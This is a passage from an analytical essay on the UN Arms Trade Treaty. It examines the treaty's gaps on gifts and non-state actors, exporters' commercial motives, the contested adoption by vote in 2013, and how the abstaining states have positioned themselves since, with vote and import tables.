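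Some proposals would have put more pressure on producers without capping their output. Stavrianakis recalls that the UN Development Programme's 1994 *Human Development Report* suggested regulating and eliminating arms export subsidies, phasing out military assistance and taxing arms sales to pay for peacekeeping. The treaty includes none of these measures. A tax or an end to subsidies would have cost the big exporters money on every sale, including those that pass the risk assessment.

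A production limit, however, might not have helped importers. Quotas based on existing output would have preserved the lead of the United States and Russia and stopped India from building the industry it wanted. Iran complained in a single speech that the treaty neither recognized an inherent right to produce arms nor asked states to limit their production. A government could want both if it meant the limit to apply only to other states, but negotiators could not have written a rule that satisfied it.

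Article 2(3) exempts arms that a state sends to its own troops in other countries. The exemption applies equally to all states, but it most benefits the few with large forces abroad. It is also easy to defend, since the state still owns the weapons and a trade treaty is poorly suited to regulating military deployments. If an army later gives its tanks to a local ally, the exemption ends because the state no longer owns them.

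Whether the treaty covers military gifts depends on how one reads Article 2(2), whose definition of transfer covers activities of "the international trade" and does not mention gifts. According to Stavrianakis, China, under pressure from its armed forces, insisted on keeping military gifts out of the definition to protect its military aid to other developing states. Peru, speaking for ten Latin American and Caribbean countries, wanted the text to include gifts and loans, as did Brazil, Japan and Mozambique. Algeria asked for controls on gifts and donations.

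The final text left the question open, so some governments stated their own interpretations. The Swiss government's *Interpretative declaration for the ATT* interprets the terms in Article 2(2) as including "monetary or non-monetary transactions, such as gifts, loans and leases". Liechtenstein made an identical statement in December 2014, published in the Dutch government's treaty database. Neither declaration binds China, which joined the treaty in 2020.

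The Swiss reading is stronger. In ordinary usage, a crate of rifles that leaves the country is an export whether or not anyone pays for it, and a gift can do as much harm as a sale. China can reply that the sentence refers to trade, and that the negotiators did not add gifts despite repeated requests. Loans differ slightly because the lender keeps ownership. But Article 2(3) exempts only arms that a state moves for its own use, so the exemption would not cover tanks that an ally borrows for its own army.

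An exemption for gifts would mostly benefit governments that use arms to win influence, and these are not always large exporters. India's defence exports were worth only $191 million in 2008–09, according to IDSA, and were mainly surplus small arms given to neighbours as goodwill gestures. On the narrow reading, much of what India sent abroad would have fallen outside the treaty.

### Arming groups that are not governments

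Several abstaining states thought the treaty's worst omission was its lack of a ban on arming non-state actors. Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, called this a "considerable systematic flaw" in The Moscow Times' *Russia Warns It May Not Sign Landmark UN Arms Treaty* (2013). India told the final conference that without provisions on such groups, the treaty would weaken states' existing obligations not to support terrorism. Some Latin American and African states also wanted a ban, mainly because of organized crime and armed violence at home.

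India had practical reasons for its position. IDSA reports that between 1990 and 2005 its security forces recovered about 28,000 Kalashnikov-type rifles and 63,000 hand grenades in Jammu and Kashmir. Most of these weapons probably reached fighters there through smuggling and covert supply. A government that secretly arms rebels abroad is unlikely to seek an export licence, so a treaty ban would have addressed only part of India's problem.

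The best argument for a ban is that officials could apply it with much less guesswork. They can usually find out whether a buyer is a government or has a government's permission, whereas Article 7 requires them to predict what the buyer will do. Armed groups are also less able to give assurances, since they rarely have an authority that can certify who will use the weapons or answer for their loss. And arming rebels is a familiar way to attack another state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by arming the Contra rebels. A ban would have turned the general law against such intervention into a rule for licensing officials.

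The United States refused to accept a proposed ban on transfers to unauthorized non-state actors. According to Stavrianakis, it wanted to keep its freedom of action in foreign policy and would not accept international controls on civilian gun ownership. A gun shop is a non-state actor, but one licensed by its own government is an authorized recipient, so careful drafting could have addressed the concern about civilian guns.

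The harder objection is that a ban lets every government veto arms for its opponents, even a government that is massacring them. In April 2013 the Syrian government, which was bombing its own cities, wanted a ban with no exceptions. Supporters of the American position would say that how a weapon is used matters more than the legal status of its owner. On that view, rifles for villagers defending themselves may be more acceptable than helicopters for the army attacking them.

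A ban would not have taken politics out of the decision either. In November 2012, France had recognized the Syrian opposition coalition as the sole representative of the Syrian people. Under a ban, it could have argued that the coalition was in effect a government, or that it could authorize fighters as a government can, and exporters would then have argued about recognition instead of risk.

Several existing provisions restrict these transfers anyway:

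- The Security Council measures that exporters must respect under Article 6(1) include resolution 1373 of 2001, which requires all states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists.
- Article 6(2) forbids transfers that break an exporter's other treaty commitments. West African states that have joined their region's 2006 convention on small arms, for example, have already agreed to ban transfers to non-state actors that the importing state has not authorized.
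- The ban on knowingly supplying atrocities and the risk assessments under Articles 7 and 11 apply whoever receives the arms.

At the final conference, Brazil asked for a duty to assess any transfer to a non-state actor, and Article 7 comes close to imposing one. India's fear of a lower standard also looks exaggerated, because the treaty incorporates the Security Council's rule on terrorists. The compromise Stavrianakis describes is a line in the preamble about preventing diversion to "unauthorized end use and end users", which adds little to these articles.

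The treaty still lets an exporter arm groups it does not consider terrorists, provided no embargo or other treaty applies and the exporter finds no overriding risk. Britain and France valued that freedom. Eight weeks after the vote, they persuaded the EU to let its Syrian arms embargo lapse so that member states could arm the opposition if they chose.

The missing ban is stronger evidence for the charge against the treaty than the count of duties, because a leading exporter insisted on leaving it out to protect its own freedom. But the omission benefits governments that arm foreign groups, and these are not the same as the largest exporters. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, for example, were both large importers that abstained, and both were helping to arm Syrian rebels in 2013.

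### Common rules and competing exporters

Exporters also compete with one another, and some Western officials openly presented the treaty as good for business. The American government said that a level playing field would leave its manufacturers in "a better competitive position", as Stavrianakis reported in E-International Relations. The Czech delegate also spoke of a level playing field, and Western arms companies expected a comparative advantage. Russian analysts feared that the treaty would be used as a tool of competition in the arms market, much as Russia's deputy defence minister did.

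A common standard can help a strict exporter, even if its own costs stay the same, by holding its competitors to the same rules. Suppose companies in Northland and Eastland can each build the same radar for $100 million. Northland's licensing rules add $2 million in staff, paperwork and delay, and bar sales to two governments that together spend $150 million a year on radars. Eastland has no such rules, so its company can undercut Northland's by charging $101 million and can sell to those two governments without competing against it.

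Now suppose a treaty extends Northland's rules to Eastland. Neither company can sell a radar for less than $102 million without a loss, so Northland's company can win some of the orders it used to lose. Eastland's company loses its price advantage and $150 million a year in sales. Most buyers pay at least $1 million more for each radar, and the two barred governments get none. If those two would have used the radars to guide attacks on civilians, denying them the radars is the purpose of the treaty. But a buyer that Northland had refused for a bad reason would also be unable to buy from Eastland.

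There is good evidence that such calculations influenced Britain, which helped to launch the treaty. Erickson's *Leveling the Playing Field* (2017) traces British policy to revelations in 1991 about arms sales to Saddam Hussein and a run of later scandals. Labour promised to clean up the trade and won the 1997 election. British leaders thought new controls would be costly, so they promoted similar rules in the EU and kept their own no stricter than the EU's. Erickson argues that they later backed the Arms Trade Treaty, whose rules closely resembled Britain's, partly to put other exporters under the same constraints. They also hoped to repair Britain's humanitarian reputation after the invasion of Iraq.

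Germany complicates the commercial explanation. It had restricted arms exports to conflict areas since 1961, so it should have wanted to impose similar costs on its rivals for even longer than Britain had. Yet it mostly followed Britain's lead. Erickson's explanation is that German companies were used to the controls, the government did not treat arms exports as a national interest, and no comparable scandal had put it under pressure. The cost of a country's own rules therefore does not seem enough to make it campaign for common ones.

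Erickson's book *Dangerous Trade* (2015) puts more weight on reputation. According to Boston College's *Jennifer Erickson wins book award*, major arms-producing democracies once balked at restricting sales to human rights violators and conflict zones, but most embraced the idea from the 1990s. Erickson argues that they changed because they cared how other states saw them. Reputation and commerce are compatible motives, since a government that adopts stricter rules for its image still has a commercial reason to want its competitors bound by them.

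There is much less evidence that the treaty raised rivals' costs. Erickson found that British arms sales fell only a little after the EU adopted its code of conduct in 1998. If that fall measures what the rules cost Britain, Britain would have gained only a modest advantage from extending similar rules to other exporters. Any advantage also depends on whether rivals join and how strictly they apply the rules. An exporter can interpret "overriding risk" loosely enough to keep most of its customers.

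Russia, the rival with the most to lose, never joined. The day after the vote, its foreign ministry said that Russia had long had its own export control system, with standards "much higher" than the treaty's, according to Interfax's *Russia to abstain from joining arms trade treaty for a while* (2013). If that was true, the treaty's rules would have had very little effect on Russian exporters. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the treaty was a weapon against competitors, unless Russia was worried less about the rules than about how Western governments would use them against Russian sales.

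That worry had some basis, because a state can hinder a rival's exports without regulating the rival. In June 2012 a British insurer withdrew its cover from the Alaed, a ship carrying repaired attack helicopters from Russia to Syria, and the ship turned back off Scotland. The treaty gives its parties further grounds to hinder Russian shipments, whether or not Russia joins, because Article 6 also forbids them to authorize transit or brokering for arms they know would be used in atrocities.

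Market shares since the vote do not show that the treaty shifted trade from Russia to the West. By SIPRI's figures, Russia's share of world arms exports fell from 26 per cent in 2008–12 to about 8 per cent in 2020–24, while the American share rose from 30 to 43 per cent. But neither state is a party to the treaty, and Russia's decline has better explanations. India and China bought fewer Russian weapons, Russia needed its output for the war in Ukraine, and the United States threatened Russia's customers with sanctions.

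## Adoption by vote and the question of who wrote the treaty

A government can object to how other governments adopted a treaty even if it accepts every article. In 2013, China and Egypt's first complaint was that the treaty's supporters had passed it by vote after states had agreed to negotiate by consensus. Ecuador and Iran added that states had never negotiated the text directly with one another. Cuba objected that the treaty could take effect without the largest exporters.

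### The promise of consensus

The promise dates from December 2009, when the UN General Assembly called a conference for 2012 that would work "on the basis of consensus, to achieve a strong and robust treaty". In the Arms Control Association's *Delegates Adopt ATT Rules of Procedure*, State Department official Donald Mahley explained that the United States demanded consensus because of a cabinet-level decision to take part only on that understanding. Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research pointed out in Disarmament Insight (2013) that the conference could otherwise have used the Assembly's own rule, under which two thirds of the states voting decide important questions.

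In February 2012 delegates spent a week arguing over what the promise of consensus covered. An early draft of the conference rules required consensus only for the final text and allowed votes on other matters of substance. Cuba wanted consensus on everything, including procedure. Israel's delegation said the consensus rule existed so that no state would see its vital security interests "cast aside by a show of hands". Mexico, Norway and the Caribbean states wanted a vote whenever consensus failed, even on the treaty itself. A middle group led by the United States prevailed. Its position required consensus on all matters of substance but allowed a two-thirds vote on procedure once the conference president found that efforts to agree had been exhausted.

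Most diplomats expected to adopt a treaty on 27 July 2012, the last day of the first conference, according to the Arms Control Association. Then the United States asked for more time, as did Russia and China, The Irish Times' *UN fails to agree arms-trade treaty* reported. Oxfam's *Lack of Political Courage by Major Players Blamed for Delay in Negotiations* adds North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela to the list. More than 90 states said they wanted a treaty as soon as possible. But the U.S. State Department's *State Dept. on Outcome at Arms Trade Treaty Conference* (2012) called for a second round of negotiations, again by consensus, and opposed a General Assembly vote on the existing draft.

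The second round kept the consensus rule, but the resolution that set up the round also required the conference president to report to the Assembly as soon as possible afterwards. Peter Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who presided, later called this requirement an "off-ramp" and argues in *Arms Trade Treaty* that it let delegations legitimately take an unadopted text to the Assembly. No state had voted against the resolution, so the later objectors had some warning, although a duty to report is much less explicit than an announcement that the Assembly will vote.

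### The last day of the conference

Woolcott knew on the morning of 28 March 2013 that one state planned to block the treaty, as he told reporters in the United Nations' *Press Conference by President of Arms Trade Treaty Conference*. That afternoon, he had just announced that the meeting was ready to adopt the treaty when Iran's delegate raised a point of order and explained why Iran could not join. North Korea and Syria followed.

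Mexico's delegate then proposed adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no real definition of consensus and that almost everyone in the room was ready. Syria's delegate read out a legal adviser's opinion that consensus meant the absence of formal objections, and said he had just made one. Russia's delegate called the proposal an "unacceptable manipulation", according to the United Nations' *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty*. *The failure of consensus* (Acheson and Fihn, 2013) reported that China and India also opposed it. Woolcott ruled that there was no consensus.

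Mexico did have a precedent. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, its foreign minister declared consensus over Bolivia's express objection, a case discussed in DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making*. But Mexico's argument in 2013 was weak, because a year earlier it had asked for voting as a fallback, which it would hardly have needed if three objectors could not block a consensus. Its definition of consensus would also have been risky for small states. DIPublico asks whether a president free to overrule objections would treat one from the United States, Russia or China like one from a smaller country, and Bolivia's experience suggests the answer is no.

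Lee's *At ATT, Woolcott Accused of Breaking Word Until Russian Point of Order* reports that Syria's ambassador complained that Woolcott had promised to declare failure as soon as an objection was clear, but had then let Mexico and others argue. Woolcott replied that he had followed the list of speakers. In the end, he applied the rule as Syria understood it.

Kenya then proposed, on behalf of itself and eleven other states, to take the text to the Assembly for a vote. The eleven included the United States, which had opposed such a vote eight months earlier. Sixty-four states introduced the resolution, and the number of sponsors later passed 100. The sponsors broke no rule, because the promise of consensus bound only the conference. But by going to the Assembly, they ensured that the objectors' right to block the text had very little effect.

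### Whether the vote set a dangerous precedent

The case against voting is that governments reveal their positions and make concessions in security talks because they believe they can block a result they cannot accept. If the majority can take the text to another forum and adopt it over a government's objection, that government may stay away from the next talks or concede nothing. The majority's negotiators also have less reason to address an objection they know they can outvote.

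The Assembly had voted on arms control treaties before, although Paraguay's delegate called this vote unprecedented in UN history. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, point out that it also voted on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 1996, on the treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators had drafted the test ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a smaller body that works by consensus. When they could not adopt it there, Australia took it to the Assembly, which passed it despite India's opposition. Australia and Russia both insisted that the circumstances were exceptional and must not set a precedent. Seventeen years later, the Arms Trade Treaty text prepared by the conference's Australian president took the same route, despite Russia's complaints. China therefore had some grounds for thinking that such exceptions become regular practice.

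In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-weapon state took part in the talks. France said that this treaty tended to undermine "dialogue and cooperation with a view to reaching consensus". In 2013, France had voted for the Arms Trade Treaty and called the near-agreement at that treaty's conference a demonstration of political unity.

Unlike the Arms Trade Treaty talks, the nuclear ban talks began without a promise of consensus, because their rules openly allowed voting. In 2015 the Arms Trade Treaty's parties adopted a similar rule for their own meetings. They try for consensus, and if that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide. Announcing the rule in advance answers the complaint about a broken promise, though a state that expects to lose the vote may still dislike the rule.

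Supporters of the 2013 vote replied that consensus gives every state a veto. Peru's delegate told the UN General Assembly that it had "swept aside the call for a veto" with a tool that put all states on an equal footing. Paraguay's delegate said that voting strengthened both the treaty and the UN. Supporters could also point to the Conference on Disarmament, which has held no substantive negotiations since the test ban. Consensus would also have hidden much of the disagreement. Lee's *At UN, ATT Passes With 22 Abstentions* reports that Russia's ambassador said on 2 April that Russia would not have blocked the treaty on 28 March. If the three objectors had kept quiet, the treaty could have passed with Russia's apparent assent.

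Caughley, like Acheson and Fihn, adds that no vote can bind a state against its will, since each government decides for itself whether to ratify. That answers an exporter's objection better than an importer's, because an importer has reason to care about the text even if it never intends to sign. Russia and Indonesia can both avoid the treaty's duties by staying out, but when Indonesia orders arms from Germany, German officials must still assess the sale under Article 7.

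However, a veto might not have served importers better, because every exporter would have had one too. According to DIPublico, the larger and more influential states at the law of the sea negotiations of the 1970s favoured consensus to offset the developing countries' votes. Importers outnumber exporters, so as a group they have more to gain from voting.

Importers have a stronger complaint about unequal treatment. The other governments gave the United States eight months and a second conference when it was not ready in July 2012, but when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected in March 2013, the treaty's supporters bypassed them with a vote within five days. There were reasons for the difference. The Americans had asked for time without rejecting the treaty, and two of the states that asked alongside them, North Korea and Cuba, got the same extra months. A treaty without the largest exporter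 would also have achieved less than one without Syria. A small state would resent that last reason, because it means a large seller's veto counts for more.

Woolcott called the consensus rule "a real problem". He thought the failure to reach consensus would make little difference to the treaty's effect, but conceded that consensus would have made the treaty seem more legitimate.

### Who wrote the text

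The largest exporters did not start the process. Seven other states did, and of these only Britain had recently been among the world's leading suppliers. The United States cast the only vote against their proposal in 2006 and again in 2008, when Russia and China abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty*. The table shows the drafting that followed.

| Stage | Who led it | What the largest exporters did |
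|---|---|---|
| Resolution of 2006 | The seven sponsors | The United States voted against |
| Expert group, 2008 | Roberto García Moritán of Argentina | Nearly all took part; the group recommended working by consensus |
| Conference of July 2012 | García Moritán | The United States, Russia and China asked for more time |
| Conference of March 2013 | Woolcott, with facilitators from eleven countries | None led the talks on a topic; China and France sat on the drafting committee |
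| Resolution of April 2013 | Kenya and eleven others, then more than 100 sponsors | The United States was one of the first twelve; Russia and China abstained |

Australia's delegate called the seven the "Treaty author countries". They had written the 2006 resolution, not the treaty, but the phrase has some truth to it because both conference presidents came from the group and controlled the drafts. Most of the hundred sponsors put their names to a finished text, so their sponsorship is little evidence that they helped write it.

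Woolcott had nine working days in March 2013 and issued three drafts. His facilitators held informal talks on particular topics. Two Jamaican diplomats, for example, handled the prohibitions, and a Moroccan handled the preamble and principles. None of the eleven countries that supplied facilitators later abstained. The official list in the United nations report shows no facilitator for the export assessment, the article that critics disliked most, although the heading "other considerations" may have covered part of it. Woolcott apparently handled most of that subject himself. A drafting committee of 15 states, including the future abstainers China and Belarus, reviewed the final draft over two days, but only on technical points. Delegations then had about a day to accept or reject the whole text.

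Ecuador and Iran were therefore partly right. Governments did negotiate, in 17 plenary meetings and many informal ones, and Woolcott says that some of the informal talks significantly reshaped the July draft. But they negotiated through the president, who decided which proposals went in. More than 190 delegations probably could not have agreed on the treaty line by line in nine days. Under this method, though, a delegation whose proposal is left out cannot tell who blocked it. This happened to India with its clause on contracts, and Pakistan complained that the text took no account of its proposals, including one on arms production.

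None of this shows that the president favoured exporters. But he needed every state not to object, so he had to guess who would object and whose absence would do the most damage. That gave the United States leverage, which it used to keep the word "overriding" and to keep out a ban on arming non-state actors. It also gave leverage to sceptical states, some of them importers. Peru's delegate said that most states had wanted a far more robust text and had made major concessions to get everybody on board. Acheson and Fihn blame those concessions for the treaty's narrow scope and loopholes. A few powerful exporters and importers seem to have set the limits of the text, which left a country like Ecuador with little influence.

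### Fifty ratifications from any fifty states

The treaty was to take effect 90 days after any fifty states had ratified it. An earlier draft had required 65. Asked about the change, Woolcott said there was "no magic" in the number and that he had tried to balance what different states wanted. Cuba objected that fifty states with no arms industry could bring the treaty into force while the main exporters stayed outside.

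When the treaty took effect on 24 December 2014, France and Germany had joined. Together they had supplied 13 per cent of the world's major arms exports in 2008–12. The United States, Russia and China, which had supplied 61 per cent, had not joined, though China did later.

But a rule that required the main exporters to ratify would have given them another veto. The nuclear test ban treaty can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later it still has not taken effect. A threshold based on market share would have had much the same effect. On the 2008–12 figures, states other than the United States and Russia supplied only 44 per cent of arms exports, so a treaty that needed ratifications from states with 55 per cent would have required at least one of those two, and neither has ratified.

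## Stated reasons, other motives and what the abstaining states did next

The United States voted for the treaty and Russia abstained, yet neither has joined, so a government's vote in 2013 was a poor guide to what it would do later. The speeches may also be a poor guide to why states abstained. Russia was arming the Syrian government when it complained about the treaty, Sudan was under a UN arms embargo, and several other abstaining states had reason to fear scrutiny of how they treated their own people.

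But a complaint can serve the person who makes it and still be correct. A tenant who owes three months' rent has an obvious reason to object that the lease lets the landlord walk in at any hour, but anyone can read the lease to check. Article 7 leaves "overriding risk" undefined, whatever Russia's motives were. The same goes for the treaty's supporters, since Britain's hope of holding its competitors to British rules doesn't make those rules bad.

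A state's motive matters more when nobody can check its claim. Indian officials, for example, feared losing spare parts but named no supplier. Motive also matters to anyone who wants an objecting state to sign, because better drafting might satisfy a government worried about its contracts but not one that wants no outside limit on its exports.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation for abstaining | Later conduct it predicts |
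|---|---|
| The stated objection was the real one | The state repeats the objection and joins only if the treaty changes |
| Protecting its own arms exports | An exporter stays out for as long as joining would cost it sales |
| Shielding repression at home | Repressive governments keep their distance, and the position changes when the government does |
| Keeping clients such as Syria supplied | The supplier's opposition fades once the client is gone |
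| Fear of depending on suppliers | The buyer builds its own industry, spreads its orders, and complains less as it becomes less dependent |

Staying outside the treaty is consistent with almost every explanation in the table, so by itself it proves very little about why a state abstained. A state reveals more when it changes its position or acts in a way that contradicts its speech.

### Where the 23 states stand

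By August 2026, the treaty had 118 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it (Solmirano, *Status of Participation*, 2026). The table combines the Arms Trade Treaty's *Treaty Status* page with a November 2025 vote on the General Assembly's yearly resolution about the treaty. The roll call is in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). All UN members sit on the First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the Assembly does.

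| Treaty status | Vote in November 2025 | States that abstained in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Yes | China, Ecuador |
| Signed, not ratified | Yes | Angola, Bahrain |
| Signed, not ratified | None recorded | Eswatini |
| Outside | Yes | Bolivia, Myanmar |
| Outside | Abstained | Belarus, Cuba, Egypt, Fiji, India, Indonesia, Kuwait, Laos, Nicaragua, Oman, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Yemen |

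Eighteen of the 23 abstaining states have neither signed nor joined the treaty. China and Ecuador joined without any amendment to it, so their objections did not keep them out permanently. Ecuador's membership took effect on 26 May 2026 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Ecuador joins the Arms Trade Treaty*, 2026). Ecuador then told a working group that the treaty needed more members to strengthen its legitimacy, according to an Arms Trade Treaty meeting record.

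A government that mainly wanted a better text had some reason to join, because only parties can propose amendments. Finaud (2019) argued in *The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) and Asia's major power defiance* that amending the treaty would be easier if Asian countries joined it. However, Varisco, Maletta and Robin (2021) noted in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* that no party had formally proposed an amendment by December 2021. An amendment also would not bind an unwilling exporter, so staying out is weak evidence that a government never cared about the text.

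The repression explanation is hard to test by looking at which states joined the treaty, because exporters that are parties must assess a buyer's human rights record whether or not the buyer has joined. Bahrain crushed mass protests in 2011, but it has signed the treaty and votes for the resolution. Myanmar's yes vote seems to fit the explanation better, but it doesn't show what the country's generals think, because the civilian government they overthrew in 2021 had appointed the UN ambassador, who has kept the seat. An opponent of the army has good reason to support a treaty that might keep weapons from it.

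### China joins and Russia stays out

China had objected to the way the Assembly adopted the treaty. In September 2019 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced that China had begun the procedure for joining, and it joined on 6 July 2020. Chinese officials presented the decision as support for multilateralism and for global governance of the arms trade, and contrasted it with American withdrawals from international agreements. By 2025 China was co-sponsoring the yearly resolution, according to the United Nations list.

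This is compatible with a sincere objection, since China had apparently accepted the text in March 2013 and staying out could not undo the vote. But nothing about the adoption had changed by 2019, while the United States had announced five months before Wang's speech that it would not ratify. That gave China a chance to look like the more responsible power.

Joining also required little change from China. It already said that it sold arms only to governments, it had kept an explicit mention of gifts out of the text, and it would decide for itself which risks were "overriding". The discretion that importers complained about made the treaty easier for a large exporter to accept.

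Russia's actions contradict its words more directly. In 2013 it called the missing ban on arming non-state actors a serious flaw. A year later it was arming separatists in eastern Ukraine, which the ban would have forbidden. A Dutch court found in 2022 that a missile launcher brought from Russia had shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over that region, killing 298 people. Russia evidently did not want to be bound by such a ban. The gap in the treaty is still real, and Ukraine now has better grounds to complain about it than Russia had.

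Supplying Assad may have been Russia's main reason for abstaining in 2013, but it can't be the reason now. Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024, and Russia still abstained on the resolution eleven months later. Russia and the United States also cast the only votes against two of its preambular paragraphs.

Protecting exports does not fully explain Russia's position either, because its share of the world arms market has fallen by more than two thirds and it has shown no more interest in joining. The war in Ukraine has given it new reasons to stay out. Since 2023 it has imported shells and missiles from North Korea, which a UN embargo bars from exporting them.

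### India's complaint disappears

India changed its explanations of vote without changing its vote. In late 2013, Pratibha Parkar told the First Committee that India had consistently sought a balance of obligations between exporting and importing states and that the final text did not meet its requirements (*Statement by Mrs. Pratibha Parkar, Counsellor, PMI to UN*). India was then making "a full and thorough assessment" of the treaty.

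Ten years later, India no longer raised the complaint about balance. In *India's Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2023), India said that it "subscribes to the objective" of the treaty, that its own export controls met that objective, and that it was keeping the treaty under review. It used almost the same words in *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025). Both statements also cited India's membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of supplier states that coordinate their export controls.

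India joined that group in December 2017, four years after it objected to suppliers judging buyers. Its defence exports had grown more than fourteenfold since 2008–09. In the year to March 2025 they came to about 236 billion rupees (roughly $2.8 billion) and included missiles for the Philippines.

India also depended less on any one seller. By SIPRI's figures, Russia's share of India's arms imports had fallen by more than half since the vote, to 36 per cent in 2020–24, while France supplied 33 per cent. India complained less, as we would expect if its objections came from a fear of dependence.

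The export explanation also fits, since a growing exporter has less reason to object to exporters' discretion and more reason to avoid new obligations. India's diplomats may also have stopped repeating a complaint that nobody was going to act on. If India's fear in 2013 was sincere, as its history with suppliers suggests, it may have faded because India's position improved, though the treaty had not changed.

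### Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba

Indonesia offers the best evidence that states sincerely feared being refused arms for political reasons. The United States restricted arms supplies to Indonesia after the violence in East Timor in 1999, and Indonesia had trouble keeping its American aircraft flying until the restrictions ended in 2005. In October 2012, six months before the vote on the treaty, Indonesia passed a law that requires a guarantee against embargoes and political conditions when it buys military equipment abroad. It probably would not have put this requirement into its own procurement law if the fear were only a pretext.

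Finaud found the same mix of motives in India, China, Pakistan and Indonesia: fear of restrictions on imports, hopes of building an arms industry, and a belief that Article 7 gives exporters undue advantages. These motives reinforce one another, since a government that expects suppliers to cut it off will want its own factories, and once it has them it will want to export.

Egypt has told the First Committee over the years that the treaty's lack of definitions and clear criteria leaves it open to political abuse. It has also said that the treaty does not stop states from deliberately arming unauthorized groups, and it still abstains. Egypt and Indonesia both explained their votes again in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

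Cuba has been the most consistent of the abstaining states. In November 2025, according to a United Nations transcript, its delegate still called the treaty unbalanced in favour of states that export weapons, and said its criteria were subjective and open to political manipulation. Cuba exports and buys few arms, so it has little commercial reason to keep making these criticisms.

Even Cuba had an arms shipment to hide in 2013. That July, Panama stopped a North Korean ship carrying two Cuban fighter aircraft and other weapons under sacks of sugar. Cuba said it was sending them for repair, but UN experts concluded that the shipment broke the embargo on North Korea. That embargo already bound Cuba, so the treaty would have added little to its difficulties, and the episode hurts Cuba's credibility more than it weakens its criticism of the treaty.

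### The yearly vote

The General Assembly votes each year on a resolution that, among other things, calls on states to join the treaty. Reaching Critical Will gives the totals for 2025. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), covers the latest committee vote, on 29 October 2026.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2013 | 152 | 0 | 29 |
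| First Committee, November 2025 | 148 | 1 | 24 |
| General Assembly, 2025 session | 153 | 1 | 22 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 151 | 1 | 25 |

Attendance differs between the committee and the Assembly, so each body's votes are best compared with its own earlier votes. In the Assembly, support grew by one vote in twelve years and abstentions fell by seven. The treaty's supporters have kept their majority but won over few doubters.

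The membership of the abstaining group has changed more than its size. Of the 24 states that abstained in November 2025, 16 had also abstained in April 2013. Iran and North Korea, which voted no in 2013, abstained in 2025. Iran's delegate still charged that the treaty puts the interests of certain exporters above international law, and added that some parties were violating the treaty by arming Israel.

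Kenya, one of the treaty's original sponsors, moved the other way. It has never signed the treaty, and in 2025 it abstained.

### The largest exporter leaves

The United States cast the only vote against the resolution both times the committee voted. It had signed the treaty in September 2013, but ratification was never likely, because it needs two thirds of the senators voting and the Senate had voted 53 to 46 against joining six months earlier. In April 2019 President Donald Trump told the National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, that the United States would not ratify. The United States notified the UN that July, and President Joe Biden did not reverse the decision.

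The White House said the treaty threatened American gun owners and bound responsible exporters while Russia and China stayed out. China joined a year later, but the United States did not reconsider. Its recent votes also reflect a wider hostility to UN arms control. On one day in October 2026, it cast the only vote against resolutions on small arms, improvised bombs and cluster munitions, 日本時事新聞 reported.

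The American decision to abandon the treaty counts against the claim that it serves exporters. American negotiators had won the terms they cared about most, and if the treaty were valuable to sellers, the largest seller should have been eager to keep it. Domestic gun politics explains part of the decision, but American arms companies evidently did not value the treaty enough to prevent the withdrawal.

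The American departure weakens the complaint that exporters keep the power to judge much less. The United States can still refuse a buyer under its own law, so it lost none of that power by leaving. Indonesia cannot escape the treaty by staying outside it, because members must still assess what they sell to it. Being able to leave without losing anything is itself an advantage that large suppliers have over their customers.

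Large exporters have been somewhat more likely to join the treaty than large importers. Solmirano counts 33 parties among the 50 largest exporters of 2021–25 and 25 among the 50 largest importers. But 93 per cent of European states have joined, compared with 23 per cent of Asian ones, and many European governments already applied similar rules. The difference may be due more to region than to any advantage the treaty gives exporters.

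### Did abstaining make arms harder to buy?

There is no sign in SIPRI's delivery figures that states lost access to weapons by staying out of the treaty. The table covers the six largest arms importers of 2020–24, plus China, which is included because it joined the treaty.

| State | Treaty status | Share of world arms imports, 2020–24 | Change in import volume since 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Signed | 8.8% | Almost a hundredfold increase |
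| India | Outside | 8.3% | −9% |
| Qatar | Outside | 6.8% | +127% |
| Saudi Arabia | Outside | 6.8% | −41% |
| Pakistan | Outside | 4.6% | +61% |
| Japan | Party | 3.9% | +93% |
| China | Party since 2020 | 1.8% | −64% |

Egypt and Kuwait were also among the ten largest importers, so five of the top ten had abstained in 2013 and never joined the treaty. Together they accounted for more than a quarter of the world's arms imports.

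Other events explain the changes better than treaty membership does. Russia invaded Ukraine, and China replaced imported weapons with its own. Saudi Arabia had taken delivery of several large orders in the earlier period. Germany, a party to the treaty, largely stopped licensing arms exports to the country after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. The United States, which is not a party, suspended sales of offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia from 2021 to 2024.

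A better test of the importers' fear is whether buyers that stayed out could still get arms from treaty members. Comparing members with outsiders is also the wrong test because exporters that are parties must assess sales to both. India bought a much larger share of its arms from France after France joined, and Egypt's main suppliers in 2020–24 were Germany, Italy and France, all parties. Indonesia ordered 42 French Rafale fighters in 2022. It had shelved an order for Russian Su-35s, largely because of American sanctions law.

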